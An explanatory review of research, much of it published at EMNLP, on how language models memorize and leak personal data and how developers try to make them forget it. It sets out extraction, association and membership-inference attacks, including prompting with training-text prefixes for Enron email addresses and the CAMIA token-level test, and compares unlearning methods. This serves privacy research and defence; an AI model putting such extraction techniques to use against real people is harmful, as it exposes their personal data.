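# Memorization, privacy leakage and unlearning in language models: the research published at EMNLP

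## What are memorization, leakage and unlearning, and how does EMNLP publish work on them?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on a very large collection of documents, mostly copied from the web, and web pages contain names, phone numbers, home addresses and accounts of people's illnesses. Researchers therefore study whether a trained model reveals such details, and whether its developer can make it forget chosen data without retraining it from scratch. They have published much of this work at EMNLP, a yearly conference on natural language processing (the branch of computer science that deals with human language), and in its companion volume, Findings.

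### How a model comes to store text

Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. For a document of T tokens, the training loss is

L(θ) = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 … T,

where θ stands for the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and p for the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. Training shifts the weights, batch after batch, in whatever direction lowers this loss.

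Most of the improvement comes from learning general patterns, such as grammar, common facts and the usual format of an address. Suppose a web page reads "Violin repairs by appointment. Call Nora Petrak on 202-555-0147." From general patterns, a model can predict that ten digits come next, and perhaps that the first three are a Washington area code, but it can't predict the last four. If each digit is a token, guessing gives each of those four a probability of 1/10, which adds 4 × ln 10, or about 9.2 units, to the loss. To reduce that loss, training has to fit the weights to this particular page, so that the words before the number raise the probability of exactly those digits. The result is memorization, which is a model's retention of specific training text, shown when it reproduces that text. This happens without anyone programming it, because training works only to lower the loss, and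 storing a string and learning a rule both do that.

Repeated text is most at risk of being memorized because each copy pushes the weights in the same direction. A page that occurs once contributes to only one of many updates, and later updates on other text can gradually undo its effect. If fifty directories and mirror sites contain Petrak's line, storing her four digits lowers the loss over the whole dataset by about 460 units instead of 9.2. Developers can therefore reduce memorization by deleting duplicate documents before training (deduplication). Some risk remains because a model can also memorize a string that appeared only once. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) also note in their survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, that memorization varies across examples and models.

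### Three leaks of one phone number

Extraction means getting a model to output memorized training text by prompting it. For example, someone might type "Violin repairs by appointment. Call Nora Petrak on" and the model might continue with a memorized phone number, 202-555-0147. A strict test checks only whether the model's most probable continuation matches the training text exactly. An attacker can do better by sampling many times. If the right number appears in 1% of samples, the probability that a hundred samples contain it at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, although the attacker still has to pick it out from the wrong ones.

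This kind of extraction requires the wording of the original page, and someone who has the page usually has the number too. A stranger would more likely ask "What is Nora Petrak's phone number?", which may not appear anywhere in the training data. A correct answer shows association, the model's ability to link a piece of personal data to its owner and produce it when prompted with the owner's name. Jie Huang and colleagues separated association from memorization in Findings of EMNLP 2022 because a model can complete the page and still fail to answer the question.

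The remaining kind of leak is membership inference, in which a tester tries to tell whether a given text was in a model's training data. The model doesn't have to output the number. The tester already has Petrak's page and measures the model's loss on it. If the loss is well below the loss on similar pages the model cannot have seen, that suggests the developer trained the model on her page. This hardly matters for a violin repairer, but if the training data came from one clinic's records, membership alone would reveal that she was a patient there. Researchers often report the result as an AUC, the probability that the test ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The result depends heavily on the choice of unseen texts, because a page of stock phrases gets a low loss whether or not the model trained on it.

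### Unlearning and the retrained model

Now suppose Petrak retires and asks the developer to remove her page. Deleting the file from the dataset does not change the model's weights. Unlearning means changing the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the chosen data, called the forget set. The model should keep its performance on the rest of the training data, called the retain set. The standard of comparison is the retrained model, which the developer trains from scratch on the retain set alone.

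Chance enters into training, through the starting weights and the order of the documents, so two runs on identical data end with different weights. A precise definition therefore has to compare distributions of models. Exact unlearning, as Xu and colleagues define it, requires the unlearned and the retrained model to have the same distribution; agreement on some finite list of prompts does not suffice. Approximate unlearning tolerates a gap. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (2025) adopts a definition that measures the gap with two numbers, ε and δ, taken from differential privacy, the mathematical theory of how much a single record can affect the result of a computation. For every set S of possible outcomes,

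Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model in S] + δ,

and the same must hold with the two models exchanged. Setting both numbers to zero gives exact unlearning. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, if retrained models would print Petrak's number once in a million samples, the unlearned one may print it at most 1.105 times in a million. Papers on large language models seldom prove a bound like this and mostly compare test scores instead.

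The sure way to unlearn exactly is to retrain on the retain set. The size of the forget set has little effect on the computation required, because the retain set is still nearly the whole dataset. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of text requires 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 4.4 million hours, and ten thousand such chips would need about 18 days. The developer would then have to repeat the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, and another deletion request could require the whole process again.

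A developer who plans ahead can remove data by retraining only part of the system. One scheme splits the data into, say, twenty portions, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions. Removing a page then means retraining only the model that was trained on it. The unlearning is still exact, but each model is trained on only a twentieth of the data, which works poorly for language models because their quality depends so heavily on scale.

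Approximate methods adjust the trained weights. Xu and colleagues write the usual objective as a weighted sum of a term for removing the target, a term for performance on the retain set, and an optional penalty for moving away from the original weights. In gradient ascent, for example, the removal term makes training raise the loss on the forget set instead of lowering it. At EMNLP 2023, Jiaao Chen and Diyi Yang trained small extra layers inside the model to do the unlearning. Such adjustments take a tiny fraction of the computation of a full training run, but the developer loses the assurance that comes with retraining and has to show by experiment that the data's influence has gone.

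### The argument over the word

Much published work leaves the retrained model out of that experiment. In *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) object that researchers now apply the term "machine unlearning" to almost any attempt to stop a model from producing something. They would reserve it for removing the training influence of a precisely specified forget set, so that the resulting model is at least approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without that set. They would use other names for other aims. Gradient ascent would count as suppression, because it lowers the probability of chosen outputs but generally doesn't guarantee that the model will be close to a retrained one. Scrambling a model's internal activations until its answers become unreliable is obfuscation, overwriting one fact with another is knowledge editing, and training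 a model to reply "I don't know" is refusal. Filters on prompts and answers leave the weights unchanged.

They argue, in part, that the looser goals have no natural boundary. For example, if a developer wants a model to forget that Paris is the capital of France, someone has to decide as a matter of policy whether the model should also avoid stating that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France. A forget set has a clear boundary because it is a list of documents.

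The rest of their argument, which is stronger, is about measurement. Many papers score forgetting by how rarely the model gives the reference answer. A model that refuses every question gets a perfect score, while a retrained model might well give partly correct answers, so the best score can go to the model least like the retrained one. Yoon and colleagues checked four common benchmarks for this problem. TOFU compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, although some later papers that use TOFU drop the comparison. MUSE makes the comparison for membership inference but scores reproduction of the text without it, treating less reproduction as better. RWKU has no retrained model, and WMDP tests whether a model has lost dangerous capabilities, without defining a set of training documents to delete.

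They also give a case where a model meets one standard and fails the other. A developer trains a model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning written by another company's model, and must later remove that data. If the model then refuses every problem in the dataset, it passes a test of outputs. Yet it may still solve other hard problems better than it would have without the data. A retrained model would lack that extra skill, so a properly unlearned one must lack it too, even if users value it.

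Yoon and colleagues accept that nobody can afford to retrain a frontier model just to check a result, and add that a developer may no longer have the original pipeline or adequate records of where the data came from. They ask authors to name a substitute, such as a smaller retraining study or a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the forget set, or else to claim only that the model no longer discloses the data.

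It is less clear that Yoon and colleagues' definition gives someone like Petrak what she wants. They grant that non-disclosure is often sufficient when the aim is only to control outputs, though paraphrased questions or a little further training can frequently bring suppressed content back. Under their own definition, however, a perfectly unlearned model may still print her number if a business directory in the retain set also lists it, because a retrained model would too. To protect her, the forget set would have to include every copy of the number, and a developer may not be able to find them all.

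### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers a person's data wherever they are stored, rather than particular documents. Under *Article 17 Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, an organisation that controls personal data must erase them "without undue delay" at the person's request if one of six grounds applies, for example that it no longer needs the data or processed them unlawfully. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the data protection authorities of the EU countries, sets out five exceptions in its *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026), including freedom of expression and the defence of legal claims. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that a trained model can itself contain personal data, because training data may remain "absorbed" in its parameters,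 and that models trained on personal data therefore cannot always count as anonymous. National authorities decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of extracting the personal data of people in the training set and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, even by accident, must both be insignificant, taking into account all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), open for comment until 30 October 2026, acknowledge that with current technology "personal data cannot be easily deleted from a model" after training. The draft lists deduplication among the possible safeguards. In a passage on sensitive data, such as health or political opinion, it describes unlearning as a future possibility, saying that algorithms that could guarantee deletion might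 one day replace output filters or retraining.

### EMNLP and Findings

EMNLP, the conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing, dates from 1996 and met in Budapest in late October 2026. SIGDAT, a special interest group of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), runs it. According to the call for papers (Arase, 2026, *2026 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing*), authors first submit a paper to ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service that several conferences share, where authors and reviewers don't learn each other's names. Once they have the reviews, authors can commit the paper to EMNLP, whose chairs make the decision. The call lists the security of large language models among its topics. It also invites negative findings and failed attempts to reproduce earlier results, which are useful here because much of the debate in this field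 is about whether reported successes hold up.

Findings began in 2020 to publish papers that the chairs judge sound but do not select for the main conference. Both kinds of paper go through the same reviews. Main-conference papers appear in the proceedings, and their authors present them as talks or posters. Findings papers appear in a separate volume, *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics: EMNLP*, and have no guaranteed place in the programme. The chairs choose between the two based more on a paper's novelty and likely interest than on any doubt about its experiments. Some of the most influential work on leakage, including that of Huang and colleagues, came out in Findings.

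## Do pretrained language models leak personal data?

A pretrained model has finished its main training on general text, but its developer has not yet turned it into an assistant. Jie Huang, Shao and Chang (Findings of EMNLP 2022) asked in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* whether such models reveal email addresses through memorization or association. They count a leak as memorization when the prompt comes from the training data, and as association when an attacker without access to that data wrote the prompt. Both definitions assume greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable next token.

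### The Enron test

Jie Huang and colleagues tested three sizes of GPT-Neo, an open model, with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion weights. Its training data, a public collection called the Pile, includes emails from employees of Enron, an energy company that collapsed. They matched the addresses in these emails to their owners' names and removed every address at Enron's domain. Those addresses follow an obvious pattern (first name, dot, last name), so a model can produce a correct one for somebody who isn't in its training data. They also removed rare domains and unusually long names, which left 3,238 pairs of name and address. For each pair, they had the model generate 100 tokens and scored the first address that appeared.

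The table gives the percentage of addresses each model got right.

| Prompt | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens before the address | 0.90 | 3.03 | 5.47 |
| 100 tokens before the address | 0.86 | 4.57 | 7.60 |
| 200 tokens before the address | 1.11 | 5.53 | 8.80 |
| Name in a plain sentence | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Name in a form-style line | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Name in a short piece of email header | 0 | 0 | 0 |
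| Name in a longer piece of email header | 0.22 | 0.49 | 1.24 |

The largest model got 285 addresses right when given 200 tokens of the original text, but only one when given a plain sentence containing the owner's name. The longer header got 40 right, because many of the addresses appear in the Enron emails after exactly that wording. The researchers acknowledge that this prompt strictly breaks their definition of association, since they had looked at the training data to write it. When they tried it on an equal number of addresses that were not in the training data, accuracy fell from 1.24% to 0.19%. Most of the 40 correct answers therefore came from training on those addresses rather than from lucky guesses.

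An attacker who knows where someone works can put the employer's email domain in the prompt, and the model then predicts the person's address much more accurately. Given five example addresses from the same domain, the largest model got 37.06% right. A simple rule that copies the most common address format among the examples got 46.85% right, so an attacker would do better with the rule than with the model.

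### From weak association to low risk

Jie Huang and colleagues concluded that an attacker is unlikely to extract a particular person's address. An attacker who has only a name gets almost nothing, and to do better needs the text that comes just before the address. In public data the attacker would find the address along with that text, and in private data the attacker can't get either. They warned that addresses might still come out by accident and that larger models usually leaked more. In their conference slides, they call only models with fewer than 3 billion weights "relatively safe".

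Later evidence mostly supports the claim that the attacker needs the original text. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, a study from outside EMNLP, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) translated passages from English web pages into four other languages and found that models still completed them with the right personal data. When they paraphrased the passages, though, leakage dropped sharply, even in English. An attacker who knows only roughly what a page was about is therefore much less likely to extract the data.

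The rest of the argument is weaker, because it depends on small models and on an attacker who wants a particular person's address. A follow-up from the same group, *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Shao, Huang and colleagues, 2023), found that a model with 20 billion weights got 3.31% of addresses right when given the name in the longer header.

### Real addresses and plausible ones

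Jie Huang and colleagues studied email addresses because of the risk of spam and fraud, and a spammer has no particular victim in mind. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of untargeted attack in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, a study from outside EMNLP. They sent 5,000 prompts, each an email header with every field left blank, to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights that also trained on the Pile. Averaged over three runs, the replies contained 374 distinct addresses from the Enron part of the training data. Prompts made from the opening words of real training emails yielded only slightly more, at 413. Keeping the training data private therefore protects less than the 2022 argument suggests, because this attacker needs to know only that the data include emails.

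The 374 addresses were among 4,963 address-like strings. Makhlouf and colleagues checked only against the Enron emails, so some of the others may be real addresses from elsewhere in the Pile, but a model asked to continue an email will readily invent addresses. In another test, they gave the 1.3-billion-weight GPT-Neo sentences that led up to an address. It produced 1,632 address-like strings, of which they could verify 27. Counting all of these strings as leaks would have given a figure about sixty times higher.

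A model may have guessed an email address even when the address is verified as real. Unlike Jie Huang and colleagues, Makhlouf and colleagues kept addresses at Enron's own domain, and they acknowledge that a model may produce some of them by following the company's format. They still count these as leaks because the model has revealed a real person's address. That is a sensible way to measure harm, but guessing matters for unlearning, because a model retrained without the person's emails might well make the same guess.

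Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, a paper at the ACL conference, tried to separate guessing from memorization. They score how much of the target is already in the prompt:

overlap = length of the longest string shared by prompt and target ÷ length of the target.

Suppose Nora Petrak's page lists a fax number, 202-555-0146, just before her phone number, 202-555-0147. The prompt already contains nine of the phone number's ten digits, so the overlap is 0.9, and a correct completion is very little evidence that the model memorized the number. Luo and colleagues recalculated success rates using only cases with an overlap below a chosen threshold.

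The study tested multilingual models of up to 13 billion weights in 32 languages. Given the 100 tokens before an email address, the largest model reproduced 527 addresses, or 1.08%. The average overlap was 0.90 for these and 0.50 for the failures, and the model almost never succeeded when the overlap was below 0.5. When the prompt held only personal details such as the owner's name, about 80% of the correct answers were Gmail addresses, mostly built from that name. The models could also complete addresses that were not in their training data, provided the overlap was high, which is good evidence that many of the correct answers came from guessing.

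Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies mostly mistook guessing for memorization. The evidence is strong for their own models, but their method can miss real memorization. Its threshold discards addresses with a high overlap because the model could have guessed them, though it may have memorized them too. Jie Huang and colleagues had already made a rougher version of this check. The largest GPT-Neo completed 285 addresses from 200 tokens of context, and 42 of them matched none of 28 common ways of building an address from a name. Those 42 are 1.3% of all the pairs, far below the headline 8.80%, but they are hard to explain as guesses.

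### Training on trivia

Zhang and Mireshghallah (August 2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, still found a lot of leakage after removing easily guessed email addresses. They took names and addresses from Enron's own domain, discarded every address that fitted one of six standard formats, and sampled 200 from the rest. They also invented 100 people and gave them decoy addresses, each made of a few letters of the name followed by a two-digit number. None of the decoys occurs in the Enron emails, so a model that produced them would be making addresses up.

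They then took three models that developers had already trained as assistants and trained them further with reinforcement learning. In this training, the model answers a question several times, a program checks each answer against the correct one, and the higher-scoring answers are made more likely. The 1,052 questions were obscure trivia with answers from Wikipedia, and none involved an email address. Before and after this training, they asked the models for each of the 200 addresses by the owner's name, using five wordings and sampling ten answers to each. They also asked the models to list any Enron addresses they could.

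| Model | Weights | Targets recovered, before | Targets recovered, after | Real addresses listed, before | Real addresses listed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.5% | 5.0% | 0 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 5.0% | 13.5% | 5 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 15.5% | 37.0% | 50 | 83 |

The models recovered none of the decoys at any point. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused in 8.78% of cases both before and after the training, so greater willingness to answer can't explain its rise from 31 recovered addresses to 74. The evidence for the other two models is less clear, because their refusal rates fell by five or six percentage points, about as much as Qwen3-8B's recovery rate rose.

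In the "before" column, DeepSeek-V3.1 already supplied 31 of 200 hard-to-guess addresses when given the owner's name, whereas the largest GPT-Neo supplied only 1 of 3,238 when prompted with a plain sentence. The newer test was different, though, because it allowed many attempts and named the company in the prompt. Still, it is hard to maintain that models are weak at associating names with addresses, at least for a collection as widely copied as the Enron emails.

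Zhang and Mireshghallah acknowledge that they tested only one collection and one type of personal data, and that their models differ in more than size. They also report each model at the point in training where recovery peaked, which probably exaggerates the rise somewhat. The decoys are a weak control for guessing, because a model is unlikely to guess an arbitrary two-digit number but might guess a real address that varies only slightly from a standard format. Zhang and Mireshghallah describe the trivia as free of personal data, but their example question asks for a named person's birthday. Some of the training may therefore have rewarded the skill that the test measures, which is recalling a fact about a person from their name. That would make the result less surprising, though developers do train models on questions of this kind.

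### How often a model must see a text

People whose addresses are repeated often in the training data are at much greater risk. Across all their runs, Makhlouf and colleagues recovered 3 of the 1,806 addresses that occur once in the training data, and 1,191 of the 4,422 that occur at least 50 times. An address in an email signature can easily occur that often, since every quoted reply copies it.

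Jing Huang, Yang and Potts studied repetition in a controlled experiment in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (EMNLP 2024). They took partly trained versions of Pythia, another open model trained on the Pile, and continued training two copies of each, one on the original data and the other on the same data with new passages inserted at chosen intervals. They then prompted the second copy with pieces of each passage and measured the longest stretch it could continue word for word.

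The models memorized little of a passage after seeing it once. With 128 examples in each training step, a model with 6.9 billion weights could reproduce an average of 12 tokens of a passage at its best, and fewer when each step had more examples. Pythia's original training used 1,024 examples per step. Jing Huang and colleagues therefore call the memorization of a passage after one exposure an illusion. They also manually examined the rare passages that the 6.9-billion-weight model seemed to have memorized. Of these, 54% were templates whose changeable parts were usually already in the prompt. Most of the others were near-copies of more common text, or number sequences and repetitions that a model can continue without having seen them. This fits what Luo and colleagues found for email addresses.

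This result is less reassuring about phone numbers, which are much shorter than passages. Even when a passage's tokens had been shuffled into nonsense, the models reproduced about five tokens after one exposure. The part of a phone number that a model can't guess may be no longer than that.

With repeated exposure, later versions of a model memorized longer stretches of text than earlier versions. A model with 2.8 billion weights also memorized more after 20 exposures than one with 160 million after 40. Ordinary text was generally easier to memorize than shuffled text. Jing Huang and colleagues infer that a model rebuilds a memorized passage partly from its general language ability, and that better models will therefore tend to memorize more. They tested only Pythia, mostly at 2.8 billion weights or fewer, but leakage also rose with model size in the Enron studies.

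### Testing for membership

Membership inference tests that use only a text's overall loss work poorly on language models. *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (Chang, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2024; published at EMNLP 2025) introduces CAMIA, a test that examines the loss token by token. *Membership Privacy Risks in LLMs*, a summary from Brave, where several of the authors worked, explains the idea with Harry Potter. Late in a text that keeps mentioning him, any model can predict "Potter" after "Harry", but a confident prediction near the start is better evidence that the model was trained on the text.

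To test whether a model trained on a text, CAMIA measures the average loss near the start of the text, how quickly the loss falls, how much it fluctuates and how many tokens have a very low loss. It corrects for repetitive wording by dividing the loss by the share of distinct tokens. It also shows the model the same text more than once, because the first copy lowers the loss on the second by less if the model has already trained on the text. The tester then either compares each measurement with its values on texts known to be outside the training data and adds up the results, or trains a small classifier on texts known to be inside or outside it.

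When set to wrongly flag 1% of unseen texts as training data, CAMIA detected 32.00% of the scientific preprints in the training data of a 2.8-billion-weight Pythia, according to Brave, up from 20.11% with earlier methods. The better version of CAMIA detected 64.57% of the computer code. It detected only 6.94% of the ordinary web pages, where much personal data appears. Luo and colleagues, who didn't try CAMIA, ran eight other membership tests on texts containing email addresses and got AUCs between 0.50 and 0.60, close to chance.

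Such a result is evidence of membership, but not proof. Suppose someone tests 10,000 preprints, of which 100 were in the training data. The test flags 32 of those 100 and also 99 of the other 9,900, so about three quarters of the flagged texts are false alarms. If half of the preprints had been in the training data, only about 3% of the flags would be wrong at the same error rates. The chance that a flag is correct therefore depends on how likely membership was before the test, which an outsider often doesn't know.

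The 1% rate is uncertain when the developer keeps the training data secret, because setting it requires texts that were definitely not in that data but otherwise resemble the ones being tested. Such texts are hard to find even for researchers with full access to the data. Chang and colleagues ran a classifier that used only the words of each text, without the model. It reached an AUC of 0.73 on preprints and 0.82 on code, so the training texts differed from the others in ways that had nothing to do with memorization. Those differences don't explain everything CAMIA detected, since the classifier identified none of the training texts in those two categories at the 1% setting. Ivan Habernal, who works on privacy in language technology, also described membership inference as evidence but not definitive proof in a talk just before EMNLP 2026, according to RC Trust's *When language models remember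 too much*. A negative result is even weaker evidence, because CAMIA missed about two thirds of the training texts even on preprints.

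## How is a language model made to forget chosen data?

If a model outputs Nora Petrak's phone number, the most direct remedy is to reverse the usual training on her page, so that the model becomes less likely to produce its text. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to language models in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*. Many later methods build on it or try to avoid the damage it does.

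### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization

This is gradient ascent on the forget set, which is the same as minimizing

L_GA = Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), summed over the tokens of the forget set.

Jang and colleagues tried this on GPT-Neo, the model family from the Enron test. They made the 2.7-billion-weight version unlearn 32 passages of 200 tokens each, stopping once it predicted them no better than text it had not been trained on. The share of the passages' tokens it predicted correctly fell from 93.4% to 31.0%, while its average accuracy on nine unrelated benchmarks fell only from 52.3% to 51.9%. The damage was greater in the smallest model, whose score on dialogue tasks fell from 9.4 to 2.6. Unlearning 128 passages at once badly damaged models of every size, but unlearning them in four successive batches of 32 did almost no harm.

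The damage arises because the loss has no upper limit. A model retrained without Petrak's page would give any one digit of her number a probability of about 1/10, so unlearning ought to stop there. Gradient ascent continues, because lowering the probability from 1/10 to 1/100 adds 2.3 to the loss, and lowering it to 1/1,000 adds another 2.3. The gradient also grows as the digit's probability p falls. With respect to the model's raw score for the digit, the gradient of log p is 1 − p, which is 0.1 when the model is 90% sure of the digit and 0.999 when p is 1/1,000. In ordinary training the gradient shrinks toward zero as the model learns the answer, so the weights settle, whereas in gradient ascent it approaches its maximum as the model forgets. The updates therefore keep changing weights that the model needs for everything else. General ability drops quickly and the model starts to write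 gibberish, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call catastrophic collapse in *Negative Preference Optimization*.

Their remedy is a loss that loses its force as the model forgets:

L_NPO = (2/β) × the average of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β) over the forget set.

Here p is the probability the model now gives to an answer, p₀ is the probability it gave before unlearning, and β is a setting the developer chooses. The name comes from preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. This version uses only the worse ones. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight,

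w = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β),

which starts at 1. With β = 1, the weight is about 0.02 by the time the answer is a hundredth as probable as it was, so that example has almost stopped changing the model. As β approaches zero, the method turns back into gradient ascent. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while the new loss moves them only in proportion to its logarithm.

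Negative preference optimization was tested on TOFU, a benchmark built on invented authors. When 10% of the invented authors were removed, only negative preference optimization with an added retain-set term kept most of the model's general ability while showing no statistically significant difference from a retrained model on the forget set. With carefully tuned weights, it did the same for 90% of them. *Explainable LLM Unlearning through Reasoning* (2026) still lists incoherent output among the faults it sets out to fix. Negative preference optimization also slows its updates according to how far a probability has fallen from its starting value, so the probability may not end up where a retrained model would put it.

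### Small layers on a frozen model

Chen and Yang (2023), in *Unlearn What You Want to Forget* (EMNLP 2023), leave the original weights alone. They insert small layers into the model, after its feed-forward networks, and train only those, which amount to 0.5% of the parameters. The training loss has three parts:

L = L_KL + λ L_task + γ L_LM, with λ = 1.0 and γ = 0.2.

The first part uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when they are identical:

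L_KL = 0.8 × Σ KL(original ‖ new) over the retain set − Σ KL(original ‖ new) over the forget set.

Lowering the first loss term makes the new model match the original on the retain set and diverge from it on the forget set. L_task is the usual loss for the model's task, computed only on the retain set. L_LM uses gradient ascent on the forget set to make the model worse at filling in masked words, its pretraining task. Training alternates between a pass through the retain set and a pass through the forget set.

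The minus sign in L_KL causes the same problem as gradient ascent, because the divergence has no upper limit either. Suppose the original model assigns a 99% probability to a film review being favourable. If the new model assigns 50%, the divergence is about 0.64, and if it assigns 1%, the divergence is about 4.5. The loss therefore favours making the model confidently wrong over making it unsure, by a wide margin. Zhang and colleagues later argued, citing Chen and Yang, that a large divergence on the forget set may be the wrong goal.

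Each new deletion request gets its own set of layers, which Chen and Yang then merge. They look for the weights whose outputs on every forget set come closest, in squared error, to those of the layer trained for that set. This is a linear regression, so it has an exact solution:

W = (Σ XᵢᵀXᵢ)⁻¹ Σ XᵢᵀXᵢWᵢ,

where Wᵢ is the weight matrix for request i and Xᵢ holds the inputs that reach the layer from that request's forget set. In one dimension, XᵢᵀXᵢ is just the sum of the squared inputs. If that sum is 4 for the first request and 1 for the second, and the two weights are 1 and −1, the merged weight is (4 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) / (4 + 1) = 0.6. That is fairly close to the first weight, but it has the opposite sign from the second, so the second request would be largely lost. Real layers have hundreds of dimensions, and requests conflict only where their forget sets produce similar inputs. After three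 successive requests, merged layers gave a test accuracy of 92.4%, against 91.0% for a single layer trained on each request in turn. Merging requires no further training and no access to the deleted texts, although the developer has to keep the matrix XᵀX, a statistic of the very data it was asked to delete.

Chen and Yang fine-tuned two sizes of the model T5 on two datasets. IMDB has 20,000 film reviews to classify as favourable or unfavourable, and SAMSum has 14,732 chat conversations to summarize. They then removed texts linked to particular names, such as an actor's or a speaker's. The table gives their results for removing 0.5% of the data. The IMDB scores are the percentage of reviews labelled correctly, and the SAMSum scores measure word overlap with a reference summary (ROUGE-1).

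| Dataset and model | Version | Test set | Retain set | Forget set | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, T5-base | Original | 93.2 | 100 | 100 | – |
| | Retrained | 92.8 | 100 | 92.5 | 6,685 |
| | Added layers | 93.0 | 100 | 65.7 | 1,200 |
| IMDB, T5-3b | Original | 97.0 | 100 | 100 | – |
| | Retrained | 96.6 | 100 | 94.8 | 26,855 |
| | Added layers | 96.5 | 100 | 70.2 | 9,240 |
| SAMSum, T5-base | Original | 47.2 | 71.4 | 70.2 | – |
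| | Retrained | 46.8 | 71.7 | 42.4 | 28,000 |
| | Added layers | 46.8 | 71.5 | 38.4 | 17,060 |
| SAMSum, T5-3b | Original | 53.6 | 78.5 | 74.2 | – |
| | Retrained | 52.8 | 77.4 | 50.4 | 84,480 |
| | Added layers | 53.6 | 77.5 | 41.0 | 60,430 |

The added layers preserve performance on the test and retain sets very well. The time saved ranges from 28% for the larger model on SAMSum to 82% for the smaller one on IMDB.

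### Forgetting more than a retrained model

The forget-set scores are harder to interpret. Removing 0.5% of IMDB means removing 100 reviews. The T5-base retrained without them still labels 92.5% of them correctly, about the same as on the test set, because it has learned to distinguish favourable reviews from hostile ones. The model with the added layers labels only 65.7% correctly. Chen and Yang count a lower score as better forgetting, but Yoon and colleagues object that this kind of scoring can favour the model least like a retrained one. Judged by closeness to retraining, Chen and Yang's method ranks last of the five they compared.

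Two of their other experiments suggest that the divergence term is responsible. In one, removing the term raised accuracy on the forget set to 90.8%, close to the retrained model's, but lowered test accuracy to 91.4%. In the other, they gave 10% of the reviews the wrong label and then unlearned those reviews. The unlearned model's predictions matched the wrong labels only 5.0% of the time, compared with 12.6% for a retrained model. With only two possible labels, pushing a model away from a confident answer makes it choose the other label, whether the original answer was right or wrong.

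Chen and Yang also ran a membership test. They trained a classifier to tell forget-set texts from retained ones using the representations in T5-base's final layer. When 1% of IMDB was removed, its accuracy was 0.542 before unlearning, 0.566 after it, and 0.550 for a retrained model. They conclude that the deleted data could not easily be inferred, but they also report that the classifier never learned its task well. A much simpler test does better. At 1% removal, the unlearned model labels all of the retained reviews correctly but only 64.4% of the forgotten ones. A tester who has read the reviews could therefore guess that those the model gets wrong were in the forget set and the rest were retained. On an equal mix of the two sets, this would be right 67.8% of the time, against 54.2% for the retrained model. The method therefore partly reveals which reviews someone wanted removed. Chen and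 Yang list the possibility that unlearning might make forgotten data identifiable among the questions for future work.

They also acknowledge that their deletion requests were simulated and that they mainly tested models fine-tuned for one task. They removed only fine-tuning data, so the experiments don't show whether the method could remove something a model learned in pretraining, the source of most personal data in a large model. Retraining also took less than a day in these experiments, and developers have the least need for a faster method when retraining is quick. Later work has used small added modules with newer models. *A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning* describes one that is less than 0.05% of the model's size and works on Llama 3.1 and Mistral. It contains a gate that switches on for prompts about the target data and steers the model toward suppressing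 the answer, so the knowledge may well remain in the model's frozen weights.

A better aim than the lowest possible score is the score of text the model has never seen. Jang and colleagues already used this as a signal to stop training, averaged over a batch of passages. *H2DF* (2026) builds it into the loss for each example. Before unlearning starts, the method measures the loss on comparable unseen texts and uses it to set a target a. It then multiplies the gradient-ascent push by

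σ((a − s)/τ),

where s is the example's current loss, τ controls how sharply the push fades, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The push is close to full strength while s is far below the target, falls to half at the target, and vanishes above it. An optional second term pulls the loss back down if it overshoots. This removes the incentive to make a model worse than ignorant, provided that the developer can find unseen texts that really are comparable, which was also the difficulty with membership inference.

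### Switching off neurons

Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DEPN* (EMNLP 2023), tried to find the place where a model stores a private detail. The feed-forward layers of a language model consist of neurons, each of which passes on a number called its activation. Wu and colleagues raise one neuron's activation from zero to its normal value b in 20 equal steps. At each step they measure how sensitive the probability P of the private text is to that neuron, and then add up the results:

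score = (b/20) × Σ ∂P/∂a, at a = b/20, 2b/20, … b.

One method sets the activations of the highest-scoring neurons to zero. To protect many texts at once, it uses the neurons that score highly on the most texts.

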